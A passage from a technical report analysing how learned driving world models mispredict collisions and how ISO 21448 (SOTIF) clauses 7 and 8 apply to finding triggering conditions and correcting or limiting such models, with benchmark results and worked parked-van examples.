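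Starting from half a second before impact, Vista still generated a crash-free future in 91 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 88. Both models missed even more collisions from earlier starting points. The difficulty of predicting the distant future cannot explain the misses at half a second, because the conflict is already developing in front of the camera by then.

In the crash-free videos, the models most often avoided the collision by changing the car's motion, for example by slowing it down when the supplied path did not. In others, the gap between the car and the other road user stopped closing because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. These two outcomes accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining crash-free videos, the other road user changed course or disappeared. In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. The van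 vanishes in Vista's version, and the car stops in GEM's.

Prediction errors that change the car's own motion are particularly harmful for planning. If the planner evaluates "keep speed" but the model predicts the outcome of braking, the planner scores "keep speed" as if it included the stop.

The team then trained its own model on a roughly even mix of accident videos and nuScenes, a dataset of routine urban driving. Crash clips made up 41% of the training samples, and the training loss gave extra weight to parts of the image containing other road users. A model could score well by predicting a crash in every clip, so the team also tested all three models on clips without a collision.

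| Share of generated videos showing a collision | Vista | GEM | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accident scenes, 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 routine clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The uneventful clips look much like the accident footage, so the difference between 8% and 86% is good evidence that the retrained model responds to the traffic situation. It is weaker evidence that the accident videos alone produced this result, because the retrained model also has a different loss and had trained on other videos from the same accident collection.

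A recall of 86% is also far below what a car would need. The parked-van example assumed a half-second delay before braking, so a car that first predicted the collision at this point would hit the pedestrian before its brakes took effect. The example's illustrative limit was one wrong ranking in 2,000 encounters, and this model missed 14 collisions in 100. False alarms would be a problem too. If somebody steps out on one pass in 10,000, a model with 86% recall and a 1% false-collision rate would predict about 116 false collisions for every real one it predicted.

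### Choosing between two trajectories

Better predictions are useful to a planner only if they change its choices. To test this, the Wisconsin team selected 200 scenes from the NAVSIM planning benchmark in which two driving systems, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, disagreed sharply. NAVSIM's official score, which runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.9 for one system's trajectory and below 0.2 for the other's. Each system had the higher-scoring trajectory in 100 scenes. The world model generated a video for each trajectory, and a fixed formula scored the predicted safety, progress and comfort.

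Trajectories chosen using Vista's videos had an average official score of 0.637, and those chosen using the retrained model's videos averaged 0.783. Always choosing correctly would have given 0.959. Because all the good trajectories scored above 0.9 and all the bad ones below 0.2, the averages imply that Vista led to the right choice in between 55% and 71% of scenes, and the retrained model in between 73% and 87%. Choosing at random would be right about 50% of the time. The team deliberately picked scenes with a clear right answer, so these figures do not show how well either model would choose among a thousand similar candidates.

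The team also ran a test that resembles the parked-van example. On a controlled route in Wisconsin, a safety driver drove a research van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy that someone pulled across the road on a wheeled cart. In three of the six trials, the dummy came from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers took 30 camera frames from before the dummy started to cross and 30 from when the driver was braking for it. For each frame, they used the world models to choose between driving on and braking.

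Vista led to the right choice in all 30 of the earlier frames but in only 9 of the 30 later ones. In the other 21, its predictions favoured driving on while the dummy was entering the van's path. The retrained model led to braking in all 30 later frames and in 3 of the earlier ones, each time in the last frame before the dummy moved.

This is a clear improvement, but the test does not cover the hidden pedestrian. Braking counted as correct only after the dummy began to cross. Slowing down earlier counted as an error, even where a careful driver might slow down for somebody they could not see. The retrained model also needs about 23 seconds to generate its 25 frames, which is far too long for use in a moving car.

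Faster models of other kinds may be less biased. WoTE, for example, uses a traffic simulator to learn the outcomes of trajectories that were never driven, and those outcomes can include collisions. The accident experiment did not test any such model.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Models also fail in situations that are rare in their training data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) use *hallucination* for a prediction that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, including ones with robot arms, mazes and arcade games, and traced its hallucinations to three stages of the prediction.

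*Perceptual hallucination* happens in the encoder, before the model has predicted anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model can reproduce the positions of the player and the goal correctly but replace the walls with those of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction relies on the wrong walls. In driving, the encoder might similarly represent a child on a toy tractor as a parked motorcycle, and the rollout would show it staying still.

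Hansen and Wang measured how closely decoded images matched the originals in decibels (dB), where higher is better. The result was 38.3 dB on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on ten unfamiliar ones, where the squared pixel error was roughly 125 times as large. An existing encoder trained on far more images scored about 36.5 dB on both sets, so broader training can largely close this gap.

In *action-marginalised hallucination*, the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling the actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring the action. Such a model would predict nearly the same future for braking and for keeping speed, so a planner using it would select the faster trajectory because it makes more progress.

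In *scene-diverging hallucination*, something impossible happens during the rollout, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found similar faults in generated driving videos. A car appeared abruptly from behind a truck, traffic lights floated in the air, and another car suddenly changed direction. Automated raters scored six models, all from early 2025 or before, on a scale from 1 to 4. Vista averaged 2.3, and none of the six reached 3, although Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgement more reliable.

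Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of misprediction come from too little training data on some combinations of situation and action. If so, it should be possible to predict where the model will fail. They derived three warning signals from the model's own calculations (such as disagreement between repeated predictions) and compared them with the actual error on 9,000 sequences the model had not trained on. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the quality of the rollout.

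They also calculated how well each signal separates failures from sound predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. But the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the signals added little there.

The researchers' attempts to prevent mispredictions were partly successful. Long tasks had dominated the training data, and sampling every task equally improved rollouts by 0.88 dB and made predictions more sensitive to actions. The researchers then collected 50 extra episodes for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, using different ways of choosing actions, and measured how well a planner performed with the resulting model.

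| Extra training data | Planner's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to visit likely failures | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

The second and third rows show that adding episodes with random actions made the predicted images far more accurate, from 12.5 dB worse than repeating the last frame to 2.7 dB better, but the planner did worse than with no extra data. The scores come from only three runs per task, so small differences may be noise. If the pattern holds on the road, a fleet could record many more hours of ordinary traffic and improve its model's predicted video without improving the car's decisions.

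Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings extend to larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view. With a partial view, more data could not reveal whether somebody is standing behind the parked van, even if it taught the model how often people step out from behind vans.

### Does the prediction follow the action?

*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark to test whether driving world models ignore the actions they are given. The researchers gave each model a short nuScenes clip and a path to follow, such as a left-hand curve or a stop, in 2,286 combinations. A separate network, which was 94% accurate on real video, then classified the manoeuvre in the generated video. Vista's videos matched the instruction in 30.72% of cases, and those of Terra, the researchers' own model, in 44.11%. Since 24% of the instructions were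 to drive straight at constant speed, a model that always did this would have scored only a little below Vista.

Newer models follow the supplied path much more closely. *CausalDrive* (2026) treats ignored control signals as a separate failure. It recovers the car's path from the generated video and reports the smallest deviations from the supplied path among the models compared. *BirdDreams* (2026) also reports closer agreement with the supplied path than earlier open models achieved.

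In the broadest comparison, *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video models, including Vista and GEM. It combined a driving simulator with a detailed model of vehicle physics and varied the vehicle, speed, manoeuvre and road grip independently. All but one of the models had some extra training on the resulting data. Ten of the 12 scored within 20% of the reference videos on following the correct path.

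The models did less well on physics. The benchmark checks whether the predicted acceleration stays within the grip of the tyres, and whether the motion changes correctly when the speed or road surface changes. The best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6% of the reference score, and the next best reached 82.9%. Another model, Epona, usually changed its predictions in the right direction but stayed within the limits of grip in only 39% of frames, compared with 90% for the reference videos. Visual quality was a poor guide to how well a model predicted motion, as DrivingWorld ranked first for motion but ninth for visual quality.

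Stopping distance depends on grip. As an illustration, the car in the parked-van example, travelling at 40 km/h, needs 14.4 metres to stop if it can brake at 7 m/s², but about 26 metres on a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s². A rollout that showed the car stopping on the slippery road as if it were dry would understate the stopping distance by nearly 12 metres.

*VehDyn* has no other traffic, so it cannot show whether other road users react correctly to the car's actions. Many tests also use recorded paths, as *BirdDreams* notes of its own benchmarks. A model can partly guess a recorded path from the picture because the path suits the scene, but it cannot do this for many of the paths a planner has to compare.

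*CtrlWAM* (2026) partly tests this by telling the model to stop or accelerate in the same scene, and the generated view changes accordingly. When the system generates a video and a trajectory together, the path visible in the video differs from the trajectory by 0.51 metres on average, slightly better than the 0.54 metres of an earlier version. A gap of half a metre would be half of the "move over by one metre" manoeuvre in the parked-van example.

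Good results in routine driving may not hold when a crash is close. When Vista and GEM avoided the collision in the accident experiment, they most often did so by departing from the supplied path. Developers therefore need to measure action fidelity separately in dangerous scenes.

### How small errors grow

A simple model of how errors accumulate over a rollout is

$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + \varepsilon,$$

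where $e_k$ is the error after $k$ steps, $\varepsilon$ is the new error that each step adds, and $g$ is the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks. Suppose each step covers half a second and adds 5 centimetres to the error in another car's position. The parked-van example needs a rollout of five seconds, or ten steps.

| Growth factor $g$ | After 0.5 s | After 2.5 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
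| 0.8 | 0.05 m | 0.17 m | 0.22 m |
| 1.0 | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.2 | 0.05 m | 0.37 m | 1.30 m |

All three models would get the same result on a test of single predictions, but after five seconds one is wrong by 22 centimetres and another by 1.3 metres. The larger error could put an oncoming car on the wrong side of the lane marking. Real errors can also grow suddenly. If a small error moves a pedestrian from the kerb onto the road, the model predicts the next step from a different situation.

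Evidence on whether longer videos accumulate more errors is mixed. Baraldi and colleagues expected that they would, and a model that generates only eight frames did score relatively well. But the best of their six models can generate 129 frames. That model also receives extra information about the scene, which may keep errors from accumulating. *X-World* (2026) reports 24-second multi-camera videos without catastrophic drift. This result concerns image stability, and a stable video can still show traffic in the wrong place.

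Wang and colleagues distinguish this growth of error inside the model from what happens once the car acts and changes the real situation. New sensor data let the planner start a fresh rollout without the accumulated error, but the car cannot recover the distance it has already travelled. In the parked-van example, gentle braking has to begin about 39 metres before the crossing point, so a correct prediction two seconds later comes too late for that manoeuvre.

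### Why the planner finds the mistakes

A planner that picks the trajectory with the highest predicted score usually picks one that the model has overestimated, even if the model's errors average zero over all candidates. The average overestimate grows with the number of candidates, so a wider search can raise the chosen trajectory's predicted score without finding a better trajectory. Suppose that every trajectory has a true score of 0.80 and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score is then too high by an average of 0.04 with three candidates, 0.13 with 100, and 0.16 with 1,024.

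The effect is worse if the model's predictions are less certain for dangerous trajectories, which is likely when few people have driven them. Suppose "slow down" has a reliable score of 0.78 and a dangerous trajectory has a true score of 0.50. If the error in the dangerous trajectory's estimated score has a standard deviation of 0.05, that trajectory almost never scores higher than "slow down". If the standard deviation is 0.15, it scores higher about 3% of the time. With ten such trajectories and independent errors, at least one scores higher in about 27% of decisions.

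Wang and colleagues note that a model with good average calibration may still be poorly calibrated on the plans the planner selects. They also cite research in which a model's accuracy one step ahead did not reliably indicate how well the resulting controller performed.

Survivorship bias can occur even when the planner compares only a few trajectories. If the model predicts a safe ending for all of them, the planner can't distinguish them by safety and chooses on progress instead. Vista's failures with the dummy involved only two options. Averaging several rollouts would reduce random errors but not this bias, because all the rollouts err in the same direction.

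### Where the failures fit in the standard

The following classification, original to this report, sorts the failures above by how well they fit the standard's two kinds of functional insufficiency (specification and performance).

| Failure | Fit with the standard |
|---|---|
| Replacing an unfamiliar scene | Performance insufficiency, with the unfamiliar object as the triggering condition |
| Ignoring the action | Performance insufficiency, which developers can test by changing the action |
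| Compounding error | Performance insufficiency, or one of specification if nobody stated how far ahead predictions must hold |
| Exceeding the tyres' grip | Performance insufficiency, or one of specification if the system has no requirement to account for road grip |
| Survivorship bias | Both kinds, but with an awkward triggering condition |
| Planner selecting optimistic errors | Poor fit, because every component may meet its own requirement |
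| Different rollouts from the same scene | Poor fit, because the scenario alone does not determine the outcome |

Survivorship bias is an insufficiency of specification if the dataset requirements did not include crashes, and an insufficiency of performance if they did and the model still cannot predict crashes. The idea of a triggering condition is awkward to apply here, because the approaching collision is itself the condition under which the model fails. In the standard's example of needless braking, a road sign triggers the braking, and whether another car is following closely is a separate matter.

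Assuming that a model's errors are unrelated to danger can badly distort a risk estimate. Suppose a collision is imminent in one scene in 10,000, and the model misses 90% of these but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 9 in 100,000. An analyst who made this assumption would multiply the error rate by the rate of imminent collisions and expect a missed collision in 9 scenes per billion, which is 10,000 times too low.

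The car can take a dangerous path even when neither the world model nor the planner is faulty. The world model can meet its accuracy requirement and the planner can correctly choose the highest-scoring candidate, but that candidate may score highest because the model's prediction was too optimistic. Developers could add a requirement on the world model and planner together, such as the bound on wrong rankings derived for the parked van. They would have to recheck it whenever the number or type of candidates changed, even if the world model stayed the same.

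Many video models start from random noise, so the same scene may produce a collision in one rollout and none in the next. The Wisconsin team generated one video per input, so its results give a rate across 100 scenes but little information about any single one. A scenario that is hazardous only some of the time does not fit neatly into area 1 or area 2. Developers would have to run it repeatedly and record how often it leads to hazardous behaviour.

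The failures also overlap. When Vista predicts that the car will slow against its instructions, avoiding a crash, an analyst could record an ignored action, survivorship bias or both. Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information became wrong, and leave the cause open if the evidence is inconclusive. Under that rule, missing crash data would be the cause and the ignored action a consequence. This classification affects what the developers do under clause 8, because training the model to follow actions more closely would not supply the missing crash data.

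## Finding the conditions that trigger mispredictions

World models tend to leave out collisions, and developers have to find out on which streets their own model does so. They do this by searching for triggering conditions under clause 7 of ISO 21448, and then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has shown that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, so the entries on an analyst's first list are hypotheses.

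The clause has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. A world model belongs under both sensing and planning, because its encoder interprets sensor data and its rollouts guide the planner. An analyst who completed each heading separately could miss the case where the encoder drops a pedestrian and the planner therefore doesn't account for them.

### Starting from a limitation or from a manoeuvre

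One way to find triggering conditions is to start with a known limitation and work out which conditions would expose it. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* for a robot vehicle that uses laser scanners to detect stationary objects and brakes for them. They began with a simple scenario, a dry one-way road in clear weather with an obstacle at the end. They then added one condition at a time from a list that runs from broad categories down to entries such as "heavy snow". Their method calls for developers and domain experts to discuss whether each condition would affect the sensors, the perception software, the decision to brake or the brakes themselves.

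Heavy rain, for example, can make the robot brake too late. The robot starts emergency braking at a distance calculated from its speed, its response time and an assumed braking strength. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², the formula gives about 40 metres. If a wet road allowed only 4 m/s² (an illustrative figure), the formula would give about 46 metres, and a robot that still started braking at 40 metres could hit the obstacle. The entry in the resulting table records the trigger (more than 7.6 mm of rain an hour), the cause, the consequence, severity and exposure ratings, and a countermeasure, which is to detect rain and adjust the distance.

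Analysts can also work backwards from a hazardous manoeuvre, and *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a common method for doing so. They draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller issues commands and receives feedback. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. Applied to the command "slow down" in the parked-van example, these are:

- The planner does not give the command, although somebody may be behind the van.
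- The planner gives it when it is dangerous, braking hard for an empty space with another car close behind.
- The planner gives it too late, less than 39 metres before the crossing point.
- The planner cancels it too soon and speeds up before the car has passed the van.

The analysts then look for reasons why the controller might behave this way, including errors in its *process model*, the information it holds about the state of whatever it controls. A learned world model fits this description, so STPA directs analysts to the right component. But a simple controller's process model may consist of a few readable entries, such as "doors closed", whereas an engineer cannot read the state of a latent world model. Analysts can use STPA to establish that an error in the model's representation of the space behind the van would be dangerous, but not to identify which vans cause that error.

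An *ontology*, a structured vocabulary of things and the relations between them, can automate part of the search. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proposes one that links scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. A software tool uses these links to generate triggering conditions. For the parked van, the ontology might contain the facts that a parked vehicle hides an area, that a hidden area may contain a child, and that the world model underestimates rare road users. The tool could combine these facts even if no engineer had thought of a child behind a van, but it could not use a property that nobody had entered, such as the colour of the child's coat.

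### A clause 7 table for the parked van

This application of the clause is original, and its numbers are invented. Under the assumptions used earlier, somebody steps out from behind a parked vehicle 2,000 times in 10 million kilometres, and at most one of these encounters is allowed to end in a collision. The developers sort the encounters into four non-overlapping groups and measure how often the planner still chooses a dangerously fast trajectory. As before, they cautiously assume that every such choice ends in a collision.

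| Potential triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Output insufficiency | Expected collisions per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult steps out by day on a dry road | Few hidden pedestrians in the training data | Probability of somebody stepping out is too low | 1,500 × 1/10,000 = 0.15 |
| Child steps out at dusk on a dry road | Hardly any such cases in the training data | Probability of somebody stepping out is too low | 40 × 1/20 = 2.0 |
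| Somebody steps out on a slippery road | Rollouts assume dry-road grip | Predicted stopping distance is too short | 160 × 1/400 = 0.4 |
| Somebody walks behind the van and reappears | Encoder discards earlier sightings | Space behind the van appears empty | 300 × 1/1,000 = 0.3 |

The expected total is 2.85 collisions, so the response is not acceptable and the developers have to go to clause 8. Children at dusk account for 2% of the encounters and 70% of the collisions. Reducing the failure rate in that group from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 270 would bring the total down to one. Needless braking would require a separate table, because it happens when nobody steps out.

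The figures in the table are less certain than they look. A few hundred tests would give a fair estimate of a failure rate of 1 in 20, but the developers would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate for adults by day is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the groups reflect real differences in the model's behavior. People find categories such as "child at dusk" convenient, but the network may not divide its inputs that way.

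### Where a network's insufficiency comes from

The column of functional insufficiencies also needs an explanation, because developers have to know why the probability is too low before they can correct it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, add a link to the start of the standard's chain for this purpose. They define a *safety concern* as the source of a functional insufficiency in a neural network:

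safety concern → functional insufficiency → (triggering condition) → output insufficiency → possible hazardous behaviour

In one example, a car meets an unfamiliar road sign that requires it to stop. The safety concern is that the training data contained no similar signs, the triggering condition is the sign itself, and the output insufficiency is the network's failure to recognise it, after which the car may drive on. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still behaves safely.

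Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list 14 concerns in four groups. Some come from the open world, which is too varied for any dataset to cover. Others come from the data, such as poor labels, or from properties of neural networks, such as large changes in output after small changes in input. The rest are about evaluation, including the reliance on average scores.

The low probability in the entry for children at dusk could come from a shortage of recordings, from labels that wrongly mark hidden areas as empty, or from a training loss that penalises a missed child no more than a misplaced parked car. The output would be the same in each case, but adding recordings with the same faulty labels would not fix a labelling problem. Abrecht and colleagues argue more generally that developers cannot simply correct the wrong output, because different causes may need different remedies.

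Their list covers perception networks without recurrence or feedback loops. A rollout is a feedback loop, so applying the chain to a world model requires an extension that they do not provide. Suppose the second step of a rollout shifts the predicted outline of the van by half a metre and closes the gap from which the pedestrian would emerge. Every later step then makes predictions that would be correct for a street without that gap. The model's own earlier output triggers these later mispredictions, and nothing on the real street corresponds to that output. An analyst would have to record both the scene in which the rollout started and the step at which it went wrong.

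### What the systematic review found

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. Several of the methods it compares could help with clause 7.

| Method | Contribution | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Traces unsafe commands to their causes | Needs expert modelling and detailed data on insufficiencies |
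| Bayesian networks | Estimate how conditions and limitations combine to cause failures | Need extensive data to build and calibrate |
| Causal models | Find critical scenarios by examining what would have happened under other conditions | Need domain expertise and are hard to validate |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Finds inputs unlike the training data | Depends on the quality of that data and on a well-chosen threshold |

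The review identifies two main research gaps: too little attention to human factors, and no unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures. The second matters more here because, without common criteria, it is hard to tell whether STPA would find more of a system's real triggers than a Bayesian network would. Patel and colleagues also report that several proposed methods still need validation in real traffic, and that many are difficult to scale. One of the Bayesian-network methods describes a single scene and leaves out how the surroundings change, which is what a world model predicts.

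The review covers papers up to 2023, but the situation had not improved much by 2025. Wan states that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions.

### Triggers without a name

STPA, ontologies and lists of weather conditions all require someone to describe the trigger in words. In a learned model, the trigger may be a small region of the input space that had little training data and may not match any description. Suppose the model fails for half of the children at dusk whose coats are about as bright as the van's bumper, and for no other children at dusk. If a tenth of the children at dusk wear such coats, the measured failure rate is 1 in 20, as in the table. If the developers recorded a thousand more children at dusk, only about a hundred of the recordings would address the problem. An adult in the same coat might also be at risk, although the table shows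 almost no risk for that adult's group.

The cause in that example at least has a description, although the table gives the wrong one. Some causes may have none. Abrecht and colleagues note that a description of the ODD can only be coarse, because the possible pixel combinations are practically infinite. Out-of-distribution detection does not need a description, but it finds unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones that cause failures. For example, a network may handle a strange-looking car but fail on a street that looks ordinary.

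Features that are harmless alone can also trigger a failure together, as a low sun, a wet road and a white van might. ISO's definition allows for several conditions that build up gradually, but a search that adds one condition at a time, as Expósito Jiménez and colleagues did in their first iteration, would miss this failure. Testing many features at once makes the failure easier to find but harder to explain, because any combination of them could be responsible. A scenario with 20 notable features contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

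The standard is harder to apply when the trigger is a trajectory that the planner itself proposed. A triggering condition has to be part of a scenario, and a candidate trajectory that exists only in the planner's memory is not an action anybody has taken. However, a scene can include aspects of the vehicle and its systems, such as tyre pressure, so an analyst could reasonably stretch the definition to include the list of candidates. Engineers therefore have to save this list along with the street scene when they run a test. Otherwise, they could replay the scene with slightly different candidates and fail to reproduce the misprediction.

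Retraining can make much of this work obsolete. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks can perform equally well on their training objective and still have completely different insufficiencies. If a retrained world model no longer mispredicts children at dusk, its developers can delete that trigger from the table, but the model may now mispredict adults in daylight. Repeating the old tests shows only whether the old triggers still cause mispredictions. Editing a conventional braking rule can also introduce new faults, but the engineer can at least see which lines changed.

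### Letting language models search

If people cannot name the triggers in advance, a program might find them by producing large numbers of difficult scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from the University of York, tests this idea and maps the results to clause 7. One language model writes a test layout, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version, all on a laptop. If the tested system does badly, the program generates similar layouts. Otherwise, it generates different ones.

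The tested system is a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The York team generated 512 layouts in this way and ran each one 50 times, for a total of 25,600 runs. They did the same with two sets of random layouts. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of the runs in the random sets. It completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the layouts written by the language model, so the program found difficult layouts more efficiently than random generation did.

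Whether it found triggering conditions is another matter. The York team count a whole layout as a triggering condition if the robot violates a safety requirement at any point. The standard's term covers only the part of the layout that sets off the failure. To isolate that part, the team grouped the layouts by the language model's own descriptions and so arrived at their finding about dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. These are the three layouts with the lowest scores:

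| Layout | Collisions in 50 runs | Runs that timed out | Runs ending at a wrong tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start, thinned to leave a clear corridor | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Dense cluster near the start | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre, where the robot starts | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Thinning the cluster reduced collisions but increased timeouts from 2 to 15. The third layout was among the worst even though it was described as having fewer obstacles near the start. A cluster may well cause collisions, but it does not explain all three results. Another possible cause is the number of objects. The language model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The random layouts used between 1 and 10 obstacles in one set and between 5 and 10 in the other, so the comparison does not separate the effect of placement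 from the effect of crowding.

In its table of triggers, the paper also attributes the timeouts to a planner that oscillates or freezes. The team did not save the detailed logs that could confirm this and left that work for later. So far they have a good collection of failing examples with plausible explanations. The robot also faced only stationary obstacles, which are much easier to predict than traffic.

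### Measuring the effect of a known trigger

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, took the opposite approach and started with conditions they could name. They tested Alpamayo R1, an end-to-end driving model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded clips. They ran each clip unaltered, then once with each of eight changes to the camera images, for a total of 15,968 altered runs. The changes were four levels of random noise, darkening, brightening and two densities of fog. Alpamayo R1 outputs a trajectory and a short written explanation but does not compare rollouts for different actions, so the results apply to world models only by analogy.

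For each type of manoeuvre, Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA looked for the highest noise level at which the average distance from the correct trajectory stayed within 15% of its value on clear images. They also took the runs in which the explanation changed and sorted them into six bands by how far the trajectory had moved. The last column shows the share of these runs in the two most severe bands.

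| Manoeuvre | Clips | Highest tolerated noise (95% interval) | Severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging to the right | 7 | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |
| Lane-keeping | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |

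Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit for all driving, which would be 50 on this test, is too crude. They propose a separate limit for each manoeuvre, which would also serve as a triggering condition under clause 7. The proposal is sensible. Nudging around a parked vehicle, which is much like "move over by one metre" in the parked-van example, may be especially sensitive to noise because it needs precise steering, but the result for that manoeuvre comes from seven clips.

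The evidence for the other differences between the thresholds is also weak. The highest noise level tested was 70, and the interval for lane-keeping covers the whole range of tested levels. Across all clips with a classified manoeuvre, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the limit of 2.209 metres. That small difference determined whether the overall threshold was 50 or 70.

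The evidence on severity is stronger. Severe deviations, meaning large changes in the trajectory, occurred in about 3% of altered runs at stop signals and intersections and in less than 1% during lane-keeping. These percentages count all altered runs, including those in which the explanation stayed the same. A manoeuvre that tolerates a lot of noise on average can still deviate severely when it fails. The study did not measure whether the car would have hit anything.

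This design has an advantage over generating new scenarios when searching for causes, because each clip serves as its own comparison. If errors consistently rise when noise is added, the noise is responsible. However, noise is only part of the trigger. None of the eight changes altered the explanation in 26.5% of the clips, while all eight did in 2.5%. Something about the individual clip makes the model fragile, and the study does not identify it. The study also found noise to be a trigger only because the researchers chose to test it.

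The two approaches would be more useful together. Engineers could use a program to find failing scenarios, then change one feature of each at a time. In the York simulation, they could move a cluster away from the robot's starting point without changing the number or size of the obstacles, and run the layout another 50 times. For the parked van, they could change the coat but keep the child and the dusk, and see whether the planner's ranking changes. These tests would help identify which features cause many of the failures. They would work only for features that engineers can change separately in the simulator, and a region where training data is sparse may not correspond to any of those features.

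## Correcting the model or limiting its use

When tests confirm that a condition triggers mispredictions and the resulting risk is too high, developers turn to clause 8 of ISO 21448. The 2022 edition, like its 2019 predecessor, groups the possible measures into improving the system, restricting the function, handing control to the driver and reducing the effects of misuse. For a learned world model, improving the system can mean adding training data, changing the architecture or loss, or adding an independent check on the predictions.

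In the invented clause 7 table for the parked van, the car is expected to cause 2.85 collisions per 10 million kilometres, against a limit of one. Children stepping out at dusk account for 2.0 of them, so a measure that prevented all of these collisions would bring the rate below the limit.

### Adding training data

If the training set contains few examples of children at dusk, collecting more data is the natural first choice because the rest of the system can stay as it is. The right data can be hard to get, though. Hansen and Wang collected some of theirs by rolling out several action sequences in the world model and carrying out the one whose prediction looked least reliable. This works in a simulated maze, but in traffic it would mean driving the trajectories whose outcomes the model predicts worst, so developers would need a simulator or a closed track.

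*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of training data for a planner that chooses among 4,096 stored trajectories. The researchers ran the planner through recorded traffic in a simulator. For each collision or departure from the road, they went back up to four seconds and searched for a stored trajectory that would still have been safe. They also looked for corrections to near misses and to sharp differences from the human driver, then retrained the planner on all the corrections they found.

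On 272 difficult scenarios, one round of this raised the planner's score from 60.67 to 71.64 out of 100. Training on the human drivers' recordings of the same scenarios raised it only to 60.79. The planner has no world model, but recordings of careful drivers would also be a poor remedy in the parked van case, because they contain no fast passes.

Gong and colleagues retrained and scored the planner on the same scenarios, so the gain mainly shows that they repaired known failures. The retraining used only traffic that replayed its recorded movements, but the planner's score also rose in tests where the simulated traffic reacted to it, from 65.25 to 78.38 after five rounds. This is some evidence of wider benefit, although those tests used the same streets as the retraining.

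### Changing the architecture or the loss

More training data cannot help a model whose structure prevents it from using the data. If an encoder keeps only the last second of observations, it loses track of a person who walked behind a van two seconds ago, however many similar examples the training set contains. A longer memory could correct this, and an input for measured road grip could correct the predicted stopping distances on slippery roads. But a new architecture has no test history, so the developers would have to repeat the search for triggering conditions.

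Changing the loss is a smaller step, though a badly chosen objective can make the car less safe. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an end-to-end driving model to maximise its overall score on the NAVSIM benchmark, which rose from 88.6 to 91.1, largely because the car made faster progress. The collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2, so its shortfall from a perfect 100 grew by more than a third, and the time-to-collision score fell from 95.9 to 94.9.

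Sun and colleagues then retrained the same starting model with a different reward. A trajectory that meets every basic safety condition gets at least 2 points and any other gets at most 1, so progress cannot make up for a collision. The overall score reached 91.7 with the same progress as before, and the collision and time-to-collision scores stayed at their original values. This is a good argument for ranking safety above progress in the objective, although the new reward did not improve the collision score either.

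### What retraining can break

Retraining a network to correct one scenario can break others, because it changes weights that the network uses in every scenario. The hazardous area therefore may not shrink steadily with each correction. Suppose a car fails 100 known scenarios and passes 10,000. Retraining fixes 95 of the failures but breaks 0.5% of the scenarios that used to pass. The car now fails 55 known scenarios, 50 of which it used to pass.

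If each further round of retraining has the same rates, the number of failures $F$ follows

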